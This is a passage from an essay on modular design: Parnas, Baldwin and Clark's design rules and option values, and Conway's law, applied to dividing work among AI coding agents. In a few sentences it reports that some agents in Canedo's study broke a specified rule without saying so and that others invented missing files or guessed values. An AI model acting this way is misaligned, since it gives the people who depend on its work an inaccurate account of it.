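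Some changes are easier to make under the division by step, which he rejected. Suppose the customer wants a page number beside each entry. Under the division by step, the sorted table already records which original line each entry came from. Only two modules have to change: the input module must save the page numbers and the output module must print them. Under the second division, four modules would probably have to change, because line storage must also hold the page numbers and the circular shifter probably needs a new service that identifies the original line. The same job can therefore be separable if the storage method keeps changing but much less so if customers keep asking for new kinds of information.

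Parnas later helped redesign the flight software of the US Navy's A-7E attack aircraft on the same principle. At the top level, its modules hid the hardware, the behaviour the Navy required and the programmers' own technical choices. The designers were betting that new equipment, new requirements and better programming methods would mostly arrive as separate changes.

A single requirement can also depend on two decisions hidden in different places. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, ran 90 trials in which six AI models built a task management program. The specification gave each service its own data and forbade the services to call one another directly. When somebody comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it. The comment service has no record of who that is and is not allowed to call the task service, which does. Agents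 struggled with this in every specification format Canedo used, and some broke the rule without saying so. In the best solutions, the router, which handles incoming requests, passed the missing information along with the comment.

AI agents that lack a fact may not ask for it, as human workers often do. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to update code for new versions of four invented software libraries, with 12 requirements for each. Without the rules for the new version, the models completed none of 154 trials. With the rules and the source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine requirements. In other tests, agents that lacked a fact invented a missing file or guessed a value. Some models reported in every trial that they were stuck, and others never did. Whoever divides the work therefore can't rely on the agents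 to ask when an interface leaves something out.

### Speed, security and style

Some properties, such as speed, belong to the whole work, so no module can hide the decisions that determine them. Parnas warned that a program built on his second division would usually run more slowly if programmers wrote it in the ordinary way, because it would keep switching between modules and each switch takes time. His remedy was a tool that worked across every module, inserting code from one directly into another when it assembled the program. Programmers would still work within the module boundaries, though these might no longer be clear in the running program.

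A test that only compares a program's output with the right answer can't detect how slowly the program runs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. One of these, ptx, is a relative of Parnas's program and produces a type of keyword index. The agents chose a method whose running time grows with the square of the amount of text, while the standard version's running time grows in proportion to the text. With ten times as much text, the agents' version would take about 100 times as long, instead of ten.

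Security faults can arise from combining two harmless jobs. In tnftp, a program for transferring files, an agent noticed that the program could print a remote server's replies directly on the user's terminal, which would carry out any control codes a malicious server had included. Receiving text and printing it are each harmless, but it is dangerous to do both without a check in between. The same fault can also occur in several parts of a program. In less, a program for reading text files, one security audit fixed a failure to release a file after use, and later audits found the same fault in four other places.

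Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, prove a limit on what tests of a program's output can achieve. Suppose an acceptable program must give the right outputs and also have some property that the outputs don't reveal, such as being easy to maintain. Then, for any set of output tests,

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{tests}) \le \frac{P(\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{right outputs})}$$

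The probabilities on the right are for programs the agent would write before seeing any tests. If it has a 40% chance of writing a program with the right outputs and a 10% chance of writing an acceptable one, no number of output tests can raise its chance of success above 25%, because the tests can only eliminate programs with wrong outputs.

Golatkar and colleagues also give an exact condition for when testing each part is enough. A user needs no further tests of whether the parts work together if and only if every possible combination of individually acceptable parts makes an acceptable whole. A speed requirement can easily break this condition. If a program has to finish within one second, four parts that each take 0.3 seconds are too slow together. A planner can restore the condition by allowing each part 0.25 seconds, but that allowance is another bet, since one part may turn out to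 need more time and another less.

Consistency of style likewise depends on every part, and is usually handled with a common rule. Shafique and colleagues gave their coding agents written standards for style and security. This works as long as the rule is right. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that conflicted with working code, the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even where it led to worse code. With an outdated standard, agents can repeat the same mistake in every module.

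### Plan, write, test

Many AI systems divide work by stage, with one agent planning, another writing and a third testing. This resembles the flowchart division that Parnas rejected because its steps shared detailed knowledge of decisions likely to change. Stages don't have to share that knowledge. If a planner hands over a complete plan that stays valid, the writer doesn't need to know how the planner arrived at it. Separation can also help with checking, because an agent that starts afresh does not inherit the writer's assumptions.

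The Linux utilities provide a test because Shafique and colleagues divided the work into five stages: turning the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, designing the program, writing the code, comparing the code with the manual, and looking for security faults. The agents generally extracted usable checklists, even from long manuals, and their designs rarely needed major revision. Smaller utilities such as ptx and tac needed only a few rounds of comparison with the manual.

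Work on larger programs kept returning to earlier stages. Many gaps in the manuals became apparent only when agents wrote the code and found that features affected one another, so the design stage could not have settled them. Some hand-offs also failed without any change in the plan. The plan for `less` correctly called for a scrolling mechanism, but the coding agents never built it, so the options that needed it had no effect.

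The clearest failure was in make, a utility that builds other programs from their source code. It passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 rounds of comparison with the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers found this when they tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and the repairs took about another week. Different agents wrote and checked the code, but they relied on the same reading of the manual, a reading that should have been open to challenge. A feature they had misunderstood could therefore be wrong in both the code and the tests.

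Other studies offer less direct support. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) reports that agents met about half the requirements when they developed whole programs. The main problems were in planning and verification, where agents left out or misread requirements. Canedo cites an experiment by Shafin and colleagues in which a waterfall process (completing each stage before starting the next) made the code less correct for two of three models.

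Parnas's objection therefore applies when later work keeps changing earlier decisions, but much less when a short, clear specification settles them at the start. Even for the larger utilities, dividing the work by stage did not prevent a good result. When Shafique and colleagues fed all ten programs random input, the agents' versions were typically at least as reliable as the human ones. Reaching that result took many rounds of repair, and a person had to resolve the ambiguities.

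### Do coding agents do better in well-divided code?

Tidier code reduces the work an agent does on a task but doesn't clearly make it more likely to succeed. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six pairs of programs that behaved the same, with one version in each pair tidier than the other. The model attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the tidier code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the tidier code, it read about 7% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. For tasks that spanned several modules, these reductions were 11% and 51%.

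Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code quality, although their result on success rates does little to favour the company. The savings varied widely, and the agent read more when working on the tidier version in 11 of the 27 main tasks. Both versions in each pair had the same overall architecture, so the experiment is better evidence about tidiness within and around modules than about where to draw their boundaries.

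Golatkar and colleagues propose that a person write a "skeleton" of the program and an agent fill in the code. The skeleton sets out the program's modules, the data that passes between them and what each function must do. Specifying structure raised the average pass rate from 72% to 89% on one set of programming tasks and from 29% to 74% on another. Describing only what the program should do added at most 9.4 percentage points. With a detailed skeleton, a small model came within five to eight points of the largest one, and writing the code cost 15 to 26 times less. This arrangement would suit people who want to keep control of the top-level goal, because they would also control the boundaries between modules.

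The gain may arise partly because boundaries let a tester check a part before later steps hide its faults. Golatkar and colleagues analyse a chain in which each step combines its own yes-or-no input with the yes-or-no result of the previous step. Each step therefore has four possible input combinations, and a tester who can check every step separately needs 80 tests for a chain of 20. Testing only the final result takes about a million tests (2<sup>20</sup>) in the worst case. The clicking dials on Simon's safe save work in the same way.

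A skeleton also gives the agent part of the solution, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of good boundaries from the benefit of someone else's design work. Excessive detail in the instructions made smaller models less accurate. Canedo cites a study by Dente and colleagues in which additional architectural constraints lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks.

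Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied the structure that agents choose for themselves. In long runs, they compared agents working alone with agents that could start subagents to do parts of the job. On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in a single file. The group wrote 22 files and passed clearly more hidden tests, even at equal cost. When lone agents divided their code into modules, the groups had little or no advantage.

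This is only an association, drawn from three programs and very few runs. In one exception, a lone agent kept a whole program in one file and still did about as well as the group. Newer models divide their code more without help. In the long runs, the median number of files a lone agent wrote rose from one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 99 in the original programs.

The value of a boundary may become clear only when someone changes the code later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests this by splitting a programming task into two parts and having an agent build the second on either human or AI code for the first. It concludes that AI code creates maintenance work that accumulates as others reuse and extend it.

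Dividing code into files doesn't make the parts independent. Lyu and colleagues traced many failures to edits in code that every input passes through. Typically, an agent added an error check for one feature, and the check then rejected valid input for another. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breakages the researchers could explain in the group runs, and 15 of 27 in the lone runs. In 14 of the 15 group cases, the agent had tested its edit, but never with the kind of input the edit rejected.

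A different problem arose when a group of agents rebuilt lua, a program that runs code written in the Lua language. The main agent kept the core and started nine subagents, one for each standard library. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. A lone agent's version of lua passed 76 tests that the group's version failed, and the missing access accounted for 69 of them.

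## Design rules: what a modular structure costs and earns

Someone could have prevented the lua failure by deciding, before the subagents started, how the libraries would reach the core's record of running functions. Such a decision, made in advance and visible to everyone, is called a *design rule*. It lets people build different modules without consulting one another. *Design Rules* (2000), by Harvard Business School professors Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, builds an economic theory around this idea. In their account, designers create modularity by settling some decisions early. This costs money, but it is worth the expense because anyone can then improve or replace one module without changing the others.

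In an interview for The Innovation Show, Baldwin defined a design rule as a formal, explicit constraint that lets people who had no part in the original design make things compatible with it. For example, a firm that follows the standard for household plugs can sell a lamp without speaking to the firm that made the socket.

### IBM's System/360

Baldwin and Clark's main case is IBM's System/360 family of computers. In 1961, IBM had about two-thirds of the American market, but its machines were incompatible with one another, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. Customers who bought a faster machine had to rewrite their programs by hand, so they put off upgrading. IBM set up a task force called SPREAD to solve the problem. As The Innovation Show tells it, the company put a group of engineers in a Connecticut motel and told them not to come out until they had a solution.

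IBM had to make some decisions before anyone could design a particular machine. History of Computer Communications, drawing on a 1966 account in *Fortune*, lists several: IBM would build a single compatible family, the family would serve both business and scientific users, and all printers, storage devices and other peripherals would connect through a standard interface. The task force estimated that the programming would cost $125 million, when IBM was spending $10 million a year on programming.

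IBM also stopped developing all six of its existing product lines, which The Design of Design's *Case Study* calls the boldest decision. This left IBM's customers open to offers from rivals whose machines were compatible with the old ones. IBM puts the cost of the new line at $5 billion over four years, twice its 1962 revenue. That figure covers the whole programme, including the machines themselves, so it is far more than the design rules cost.

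*Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) describes the new design as having a core and about 25 modules. It sold very well. IBM's gross income rose from $3.6 billion to $8.3 billion between the start of 1966 and the end of 1971, according to History of Information's *Origins of the IBM System/360*.

Other firms also gained by selling disk drives and other devices that plugged into IBM's machines and performed better for the price, which surprised and annoyed IBM's managers. The interfaces were too simple to patent, so IBM could only sue these firms after they had entered the market. By 1980, more than 200 new firms had joined the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole systems. That year, the market value of this cluster of firms passed IBM's. Baldwin and Henkel (2014) discuss the general problem that a firm with a modular product may find it hard to protect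 its intellectual property and keep the value it creates.

Baldwin and Clark's book concluded that the change in computer design was necessary, but not sufficient, to explain the break-up of the computer industry. In a retrospective on the book, Baldwin accepts the criticism that they had inferred causation from one event following another in a single case.

### Six ways to change a modular design

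Baldwin and Clark described six changes, which they called operators, that designers can make once a system has modules. They required a real example of each from the history of computing.

| Operator | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Divides one design into modules | IBM's division of System/360 |
| Substitute | Replaces one version of a module with another | Rival disk drives in place of IBM's |
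| Augment | Adds a module that does something new | VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, on personal computers |
| Exclude | Leaves a module out | Small computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, which buyers could extend later |
| Invert | Turns a function buried in several modules into one that they share | Common tools in the Unix operating system |
| Port | Gives a module a new interface so that it works in other systems | Unix, rewritten in the C language to run on different makers' computers |

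The conference organiser could use all six modular operators. Splitting catering into food and drink lets a second supplier bid. The organiser might also substitute a cheaper caterer, add a live video stream or leave out the printed badges. If the caterer and the badge printer each keep a guest list, the organiser could invert that function by replacing both lists with a shared one. The registration system might also be used for another event.

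Baldwin hoped that designers would plan in these terms, but hardly anyone did, and she now calls the operators "a bust" as a theory of how designs evolve. People tend to plan changes in groups, because one change may be worthless without another. For example, a vegetarian menu is of little use unless the registration form asks what people eat. This makes the value of a single step hard to define, which is also a problem for the book's financial argument.

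### What it is worth to keep the old version

That argument draws on the theory of financial options. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something. Designers who commission a new version of a module have such a right, because they can use the new version if it is better. If it isn't, they keep the old one and lose only what they spent on the attempt.

Baldwin and Clark's formula for the *net option value* of module *i* is

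$$\text{NOV}_i=\max_{k}\left\{\sigma_i\sqrt{n_i}\;Q(k)-C_i\,k-Z_i\right\}$$

- *k* is the number of new versions that the designers try. They choose the number that gives the highest value, and if every number gives a loss, they try none and the value is zero.
- *σ<sub>i</sub>* (sigma) is the module's technical potential, meaning how widely the value of new versions varies for each task in it.
- *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tasks in the module. Multiplying *σ<sub>i</sub>* by the square root of *n<sub>i</sub>* gives the standard deviation of a new version's value.
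- *Q*(*k*) is the expected gain from the best of *k* attempts, in standard deviations, where the gain is zero if the old version beats them all.
- *C<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of designing and testing one new version.
- *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of the module's visibility, meaning the changes that designers must make to other modules that depend on its details.

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) values a whole system by adding up the net option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. If the result is positive, the architecture is worth building.

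The formula assumes that the values of new versions follow a bell curve centred on the old one. A single attempt therefore has an even chance of being worse, and the designers discard it if it is. When it is better, the average gain is 0.80 standard deviations, so *Q*(1) is half of that, 0.40. *Q*(2) is 0.68 and *Q*(10) is 1.54.

Suppose a product's new versions have a total variance of 1, its modules share this variance equally, and attempts cost nothing. The variances of independent modules add up, so with four modules, each has a variance of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 1/2.

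| Number of modules | Standard deviation of each | Gain from one attempt at each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

The total is 0.40 times the square root of the number of modules. Designers of an undivided product have to accept or reject its improvements and mistakes together, but with 25 modules they can keep each improvement and discard each mistake.

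Baldwin reports that in a thought experiment based on System/360, a modular system could be worth 25 times as much as an undivided one, or more. The example above reaches about that ratio if designers make 25 attempts at each of 25 modules, for a gain of 9.8, but only one attempt at the undivided product. With 25 attempts, the undivided product would gain 1.97, so with equal effort the modular product gains five times as much. The rest of the ratio comes from making more attempts.

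*Q*(*k*) also assumes that somebody can recognise the best attempt. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, a design process has option value only if its outcome is uncertain beforehand and people can rank the results afterwards and choose which to use. If a user can't tell whether a new chapter is better than the old one, even the 0.40 from the first attempt disappears.

### What removes the gain

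The gain depends on being able to accept or reject each module separately. If the 25 modules fall into five groups, and the new modules in a group work only with one another, the designers in effect have five modules, and the total gain falls from 2.0 to 0.89. If every new module needs every other new module, the gain falls back to 0.40.

Testing can be just as damaging. Suppose designers can judge a new module only by putting it into the whole product, and each test costs 0.1. The undivided product earns 0.30 after its one test. Four modules earn 0.80 less 0.40 for tests, or 0.40. With 25 modules, each attempt has an expected gain of only 0.08, which is less than the cost of a test, so nobody would try any of them. Four is the best number here, but a cheaper test would make more modules worthwhile. If the modules also affect one another, the designers may have to test combinations of old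 and new versions, and 25 modules have about 34 million combinations.

Designers must also pay for the rules. In the example, a product with 25 modules earns 1.6 more in each round of redesign than an undivided one. Rules that cost more than 1.6 would therefore lose money if there were only one round, but designers could spend up to 16 if there were ten rounds with the same opportunities. System/360 had many rounds, and its direct descendants still brought in more than half of IBM's gross income in 1982. The organiser of a one-off conference has much less reason to write detailed rules than the organiser of an annual one.

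Much of the effort goes into finding out what the rules must cover. Baldwin explains that to fill in a dependency matrix, someone usually has to interview the people who do the work, and they may not be aware of what they know. Most companies do not think this is worth the expense and disruption, so they let their systems grow and discover the dependencies later, when they cause errors and delays. The method also requires an existing process, so it helps less when people are doing something for the first time.

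Unwritten rules are especially risky when a design changes. An example from the interview for The Innovation Show is the Chevy Vega, a small car from a company used to making large ones. The engine compartment was smaller, and what the engineers knew about fitting parts into a large car no longer applied. On the test track, the hood rippled with vibration and fasteners sheared off.

### The missing sigma

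Nobody has found a good way to measure *σ*. Analysts can use a share's past price movements to estimate how much its price will vary, but a module has no share price. Baldwin recalls that serious practitioners kept asking "where do we get sigma?" She put the question off for 15 years, hoping for a quick fix, then concluded that for many technologies there is no practical way to estimate it reliably.

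Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied the theory to software. They represented Parnas's two designs for the keyword index as dependency matrices, using an extended form of the matrix that they developed, and calculated the designs' option values. Their results were consistent with Parnas's conclusions. This is a useful check that the formula captures what software engineers mean by a good division. But the researchers chose a famous example whose answer they already knew, so the study provides little evidence about whether the formula could guide a team that didn't know which division was better.

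Teams need that guidance. Cai and Sullivan's *A value-oriented theory of modularity in design* describes engineers who wanted to restructure a software tool because they expected to deliver features faster afterwards. Their managers refused because they worried about interrupting new features and the revenue from them, and had no clear model of the benefits. The engineers couldn't quantify what the company would gain. The managers may have been right, but neither side could show whether restructuring was worthwhile.

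For her second volume, Baldwin gave up estimating probabilities and kept to claims that hold for any distribution of outcomes. The central one comes from the economist Robert Merton, who proved that a collection of separate options is worth at least as much as one option on the whole collection. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the improvement in module *i*, which may be negative, then

$$\sum_i \max(0,x_i)\;\ge\;\max\Big(0,\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

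If one new module is better by 3 and another is worse by 2, designers who can choose separately gain 3, while those who must take both or neither gain 1. Choosing separately does at least as well whatever *σ* is, as long as the improvements add up. We can't tell from this how large the difference will be, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular set of rules is worthwhile.

### Define, count and pay

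Once a product has modules, a firm can buy some of them from other firms. Baldwin asked why firms buy and sell at some points in production and not at others. She pictured production as a network of tasks, with material, energy and information passing between them. To turn one of these transfers into a sale, the two sides must define what changes hands, count or measure it, and agree on a payment. This takes the least work at a *thin crossing point*, where only a few simple things pass from one module to another.

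Her example is a medieval smithy that makes a pot hook for a kitchen. The five people in the smithy constantly exchange tools, iron and instructions, and the five in the kitchen interact just as much with one another. Only the finished hook passes between the two groups. Both sides know what a pot hook is, anyone can count hooks, and the cook knows what one is worth. If the kitchen tried to buy a half-forged hook, the two groups would need to discuss much more.

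When one company designs a laptop and another designs its disk drive, each design depends on the other, so the crossing point between the companies is thick. If the laptop company pays only for finished drives, the drive maker earns nothing by answering the laptop designers' questions and will tend to neglect them. If it pays for every answer, the drive maker has a reason to send answers nobody needs. Baldwin expects a contract somewhere between the two to work better, and a long relationship based on trust to work better still.

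Firms can also make a thick crossing point thinner by writing testable requirements. In 1994, a car manufacturer that wanted a new plastic for its interiors wrote eight requirements, including heat resistance, strength and cost, each with a test and a standard to meet. The plastics company could then do most of the work alone. But the car manufacturer also wanted a "rich, lustrous appearance", which its designers could not define or test for. The two companies sent samples back and forth until they solved the problem, and the contract included no measure of that work and no payment for it.

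Baldwin's three requirements apply well to handing a subtask to an AI system. Suppose a shop owner wants the totals from 500 invoices in a spreadsheet. She can name the columns, check the sums, and compare the price with a clerk's wages. If she wants a brochure that feels like her shop, she has to look at samples, as the car manufacturer does. An AI system can produce 20 samples for very little money, but reviewing them at three minutes each takes her an hour. The definition of a bounded subtask covers only the first of Baldwin's requirements, since the owner may not be able to measure or value a stated output.

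Neglect like the drive maker's can also arise when a developer trains an agent to pass certain tests, because the training gives the agent no reason to supply anything the tests leave out. Trust and the prospect of future orders can give a human supplier some reason to do so, but it isn't clear what would do the same for an AI system.

Some work involves so many transfers between people that defining and counting them all would cost more than the work is worth. Baldwin thinks this is a main reason firms exist. She describes them as *transaction-free zones*, where people can help one another without recording each exchange. In one of her examples, a chief mould-maker on a routine check saw that friction was about to damage a mould. Another mould-maker helped with the grinding, and they saved it. Nobody had ordered this work in advance. Restricting an AI system to its own subtask makes it safer,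 but also keeps it from noticing problems elsewhere and helping in this way.

### When AI labour is cheap

In the interview for The Innovation Show, Baldwin said that AI agents are modules, and that companies will have to map the tasks and transfers in their workflows to connect the agents. This follows naturally from her theory, but she offered no test of it. An agent is a worker, though, and the tasks it is given don't necessarily form a module. She also found most companies unwilling to pay for this mapping. AI systems might make it cheaper by reading a company's messages and records, but those would not contain the kind of knowledge the Vega's engineers had.

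If AI lowers the cost of a design attempt, designers can make more attempts, which makes a modular design more attractive under the net option value formula. Going from one attempt to ten raises *Q* from 0.40 to 1.54, which adds 1.14 to the value of an undivided product. With 25 modules, it adds 5.7, or five times as much. This advantage depends on the attempts being different, because ten copies of a model that produce the same design are worth no more than one.

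Testing also has to be cheap. Ten attempts at each of 25 modules produce 250 versions to test, with a total gain of 7.7 before testing costs. At 0.03 per test, testing costs 7.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.2. Four attempts per module would be best, with a net gain of about 2.2. When AI designs the modules and people test them, the cost of people's time limits how many attempts are worth making.

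The argument also holds only if there is an old version to fall back on or the product can do without the module. Baldwin (2024), in *Design Rules, Volume 2*, places technologies on a spectrum according to how strongly their parts need one another. In the retrospective, she illustrates this with a cake, in which butter, sugar, eggs and flour are essential, while icing, fruit and candles are optional. If an AI system makes bad icing, the baker can serve the cake plain, but if it gets the flour wrong, the baker needs an earlier recipe to go back to. Optional parts are therefore easier to hand out for a first attempt.

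Cheap AI labour can also make design rules unnecessary, because redoing the whole product may be easier than writing rules for dividing it. In the example, about 27 complete rewrites gain as much as one attempt at each of 25 modules. If a rewrite takes a few minutes and a test is quick, someone with a small program might reasonably choose the rewrites. But matching ten attempts per module would take on the order of 100 trillion rewrites, because nearly all the parts would have to turn out well in the same rewrite. The exact number depends on the assumed bell curve, but matching those attempts would still be difficult under most other distributions.

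Rapid progress in AI also favours rewriting. The formula assumes that a new version is no better on average than the old one, which is a poor assumption when a much stronger model has just appeared. Suppose the stronger model's rewrites are better by 5 on average. One rewrite of the whole system then gains 5.0, and one attempt at each of 25 modules gains 5.4. The advantage of modules shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4 because most of the benefit now comes from replacing everything. Wei, Xin and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *AI Adoption Is Testing Modular Firms*. They think companies will need to reconfigure their existing capabilities rapidly to stay competitive.

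Design rules remain necessary wherever other people have built on the product. IBM's customers wanted their old programs to run on the next machine, so even a much better design would have been useless to them if it broke those programs. Inside the product, though, a single AI system that can rewrite everything has little need for design rules.

This matters to people who want to give AI systems only bounded subtasks, because a system that rewrites the whole product has access to the whole job. To keep the system's work small, they may have to pay for boundaries that the product doesn't need. In the last example, the rules would cost 1 and bring in only 0.4, so keeping the work divided would cost a net 0.6.

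## Conway's law: how the division of workers shapes the product

Design rules are boundaries chosen in advance, but a product can also acquire boundaries that nobody chose, because of how an organisation divided the people who made it. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. He meant this to cover laws, transport systems and explanations of plane crashes as well as computer programs. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article, saying he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it, and Fred Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, named the idea "Conway's law".

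### Conway's argument

Conway drew a system as a set of parts, with a line between any two that have to work together. He drew the organisation in the same way, with a line between any two groups that communicate. He then reasoned as follows:

1. Some group designed each part, and one group may have designed several.
2. If two parts work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so they communicated. A thermostat can switch on a boiler, for example, only if both use the same signal.
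3. If two parts do not work together, their designers had nothing to agree on, so no line joins them.
4. The two drawings therefore match, except that parts designed by one group merge into a single point in the drawing of the organisation.

Comparing a finished product with the organisation that made it does not establish which shaped the other. To establish that, Conway needed two more premises: many different designs can meet the same requirement, and an organisation can't freely change who talks to whom. If a design needs close cooperation between two groups that have no way to communicate, the organisation can't pursue it effectively and will choose another. Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased", because each delegation rules out some designs.

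A strict hierarchy rules out many direct conversations between workers. Conway noted that managers usually gave each person one superior and at most about seven subordinates. If a manager and seven subordinates communicate only along the lines of command, just seven of the 28 possible pairs can talk directly. When a feature requires two subordinates to work out details together, they have to do so through the manager. The same limit applies to an AI agent with seven subagents that report only to it.

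### What he proved and what he observed

The proof has gaps in both directions. Two designers can make their parts fit together without talking if both follow a published standard, or if one studies the other's finished part. People also communicate about parts that turn out to have no connection.

Conway conceded in a note that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If following the same standard counts, the claim is close to true by definition but is little help in working out who needs to talk. He suggested that it might instead rest on the observation that a group almost never compromises its own design for another group unless it has to.

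Conway's evidence was a few anecdotes. In one, a research organisation assigned five people to write a compiler for the programming language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. But the organisation had estimated how hard each job was before assigning people, and a harder compiler might need more phases however many people write it.

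### Do people talk where the parts meet?

Later researchers used the term *mirroring* for the match between who communicates with whom and which parts of the product depend on which. Several studied a single project in detail. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles found that teams on a jet engine project strongly tended to communicate where important parts of the design met. Mismatches were more likely when a dependency crossed a boundary between groups of people or between engine systems. Cataldo and co-authors found that software developers finished tasks faster when their contacts matched the dependencies in the code.

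MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, point out that these studies take the product's dependencies as given. The studies support the practical rule that people whose parts depend on each other should talk, but they don't show that the organisation shaped the parts. The product can also shape the organisation. Sanchez and Mahoney argued in 1996 that "products design organizations" (quoted in *Architectural Correspondence or Architectural Misting*), because a product's design largely determines what coordination its makers need.

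### The same kind of program from two kinds of organisation

To separate the two directions, MacCormack and colleagues compared pairs of programs that did the same job but came from different kinds of organisation. One program in each pair came from a loosely connected open-source community, and the other came from a small team that worked closely together, usually inside a company. GnuCash, one of the open-source programs, listed 138 contributors, whose email addresses suggested 76 organisations in 27 countries. If Conway was right, the loosely connected groups should have produced more modular programs.

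The researchers measured modularity by *propagation cost*, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, either directly or through a chain of other files. They started with a dependency matrix *M*, with a 1 wherever the file in the row uses a function in the file in the column. Multiplying *M* by itself finds chains of two links, multiplying again finds chains of three, and so on. Adding these matrices together gives

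$$V = M^0 + M^1 + M^2 + \dots$$

where *M*<sup>0</sup> counts each file as depending on itself. The propagation cost is the share of cells in *V* that are not zero.

Propagation cost depends on the pattern of links as well as their number. Suppose a program has six files, so that *V* has 36 cells. If file A uses each of the other five directly, 11 cells are nonzero and the propagation cost is 31%. If A uses B, B uses C, and so on down to F, there are still five direct links, but 21 cells are nonzero and the propagation cost is 58%.

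| Type of program | Loosely connected makers | Closely connected makers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, pair of similar size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

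In every pair, the closely connected makers produced the less modular program, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. MacCormack and colleagues give a factor of up to eight, which is close to the ratio between the highest and lowest figures in the table, but those figures come from different pairs. If the two programs in each pair were equally likely to be the more modular one, the open-source program would be more modular in all five pairs about 3% of the time. The number of direct links does not explain the gap, since StarCalc had a lower density of them than Gnumeric but more than twice the propagation cost.

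Gnumeric was much less modular than the other open-source programs, perhaps because a few people did most of the work. One person made almost 40% of its recorded changes, and four people made about 70%. On the Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1%, the four most active contributors made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues conclude that Gnumeric came from a small, close team and therefore supports Conway's law. But they looked for this explanation after seeing the result. They also acknowledge that spreadsheets may need a more tightly connected design, and that Gnumeric's tightly connected code may have driven contributors away.

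That last possibility applies to the whole study. Volunteers may choose projects whose code is already modular, because they can contribute without understanding all of it. A founder may also make a program modular to attract them. In either case, the program's structure would explain the organisation at least as much as the reverse. The researchers expect several of these causes to operate together.

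MacCormack and colleagues also classified the organisations roughly. They judged how closely people worked together mainly from the type of organisation and the number and location of its contributors, without records of who talked to whom. For example, they counted MySQL as loosely connected, although a Swedish company sponsored it. The study gives good evidence that a program's purpose doesn't fix its structure, but weaker evidence that communication between its developers does.

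For physical products, *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* examined 100 components and supply relationships at three firms in the air conditioning industry. Firms and their suppliers shared less information about loosely connected components, provided the component's own design was stable. This fits Parnas's view that drawing a boundary means predicting what will stay fixed, since people can stop discussing an interface only while it stays the same.

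### A tidy product can come from a tangled problem

Suppose a publisher wants a guidebook to a town and assigns the food, the history and the walks to three writers who cannot contact one another. The book will have three self-contained chapters. One writer working alone might have planned a walk that tells the story of the harbour and ends at a fish restaurant, but the three writers had no way to produce that. The chapters are separate because the publisher divided the job that way, so they don't show that guidebooks divide neatly by topic.

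A modular-looking product is poor evidence that the problem was modular. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the one-file and 22-file versions of delta were copies of the same program, so the difference came from how the agents worked.

To find out whether a job is separable, a planner has to compare the divided version with one made by somebody who could see the whole job, to see which serves the top-level goal better. Readers might like the guidebook with three separate chapters just as much, in which case the missing links between chapters did not matter.

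A person who splits work into bounded subtasks for AI systems before anyone understands the work has already made some of the design decisions, perhaps without realising it. Conway observed that a team needs at least a preliminary idea of the system before it can assign the work, and that the first design is almost never the best one. He therefore wanted design organisations to stay lean and flexible.

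Organisations find this hard. Conway thought that people hate to abandon their own designs, and that managers whose prestige depends on their budgets have a reason to keep their groups large. MacCormack and colleagues describe Henderson and Clark's study of photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips. Each new generation of machines brought a new market leader, because the components were linked in new ways and the leading firms had organised themselves around the old links.

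### When everyone can see the product

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviews 142 empirical studies of mirroring and discusses its exceptions. The paper describes mirroring as an approach to technical problems that conserves scarce cognitive resources. If that is the purpose of mirroring, people can do without it when something else conserves those resources.

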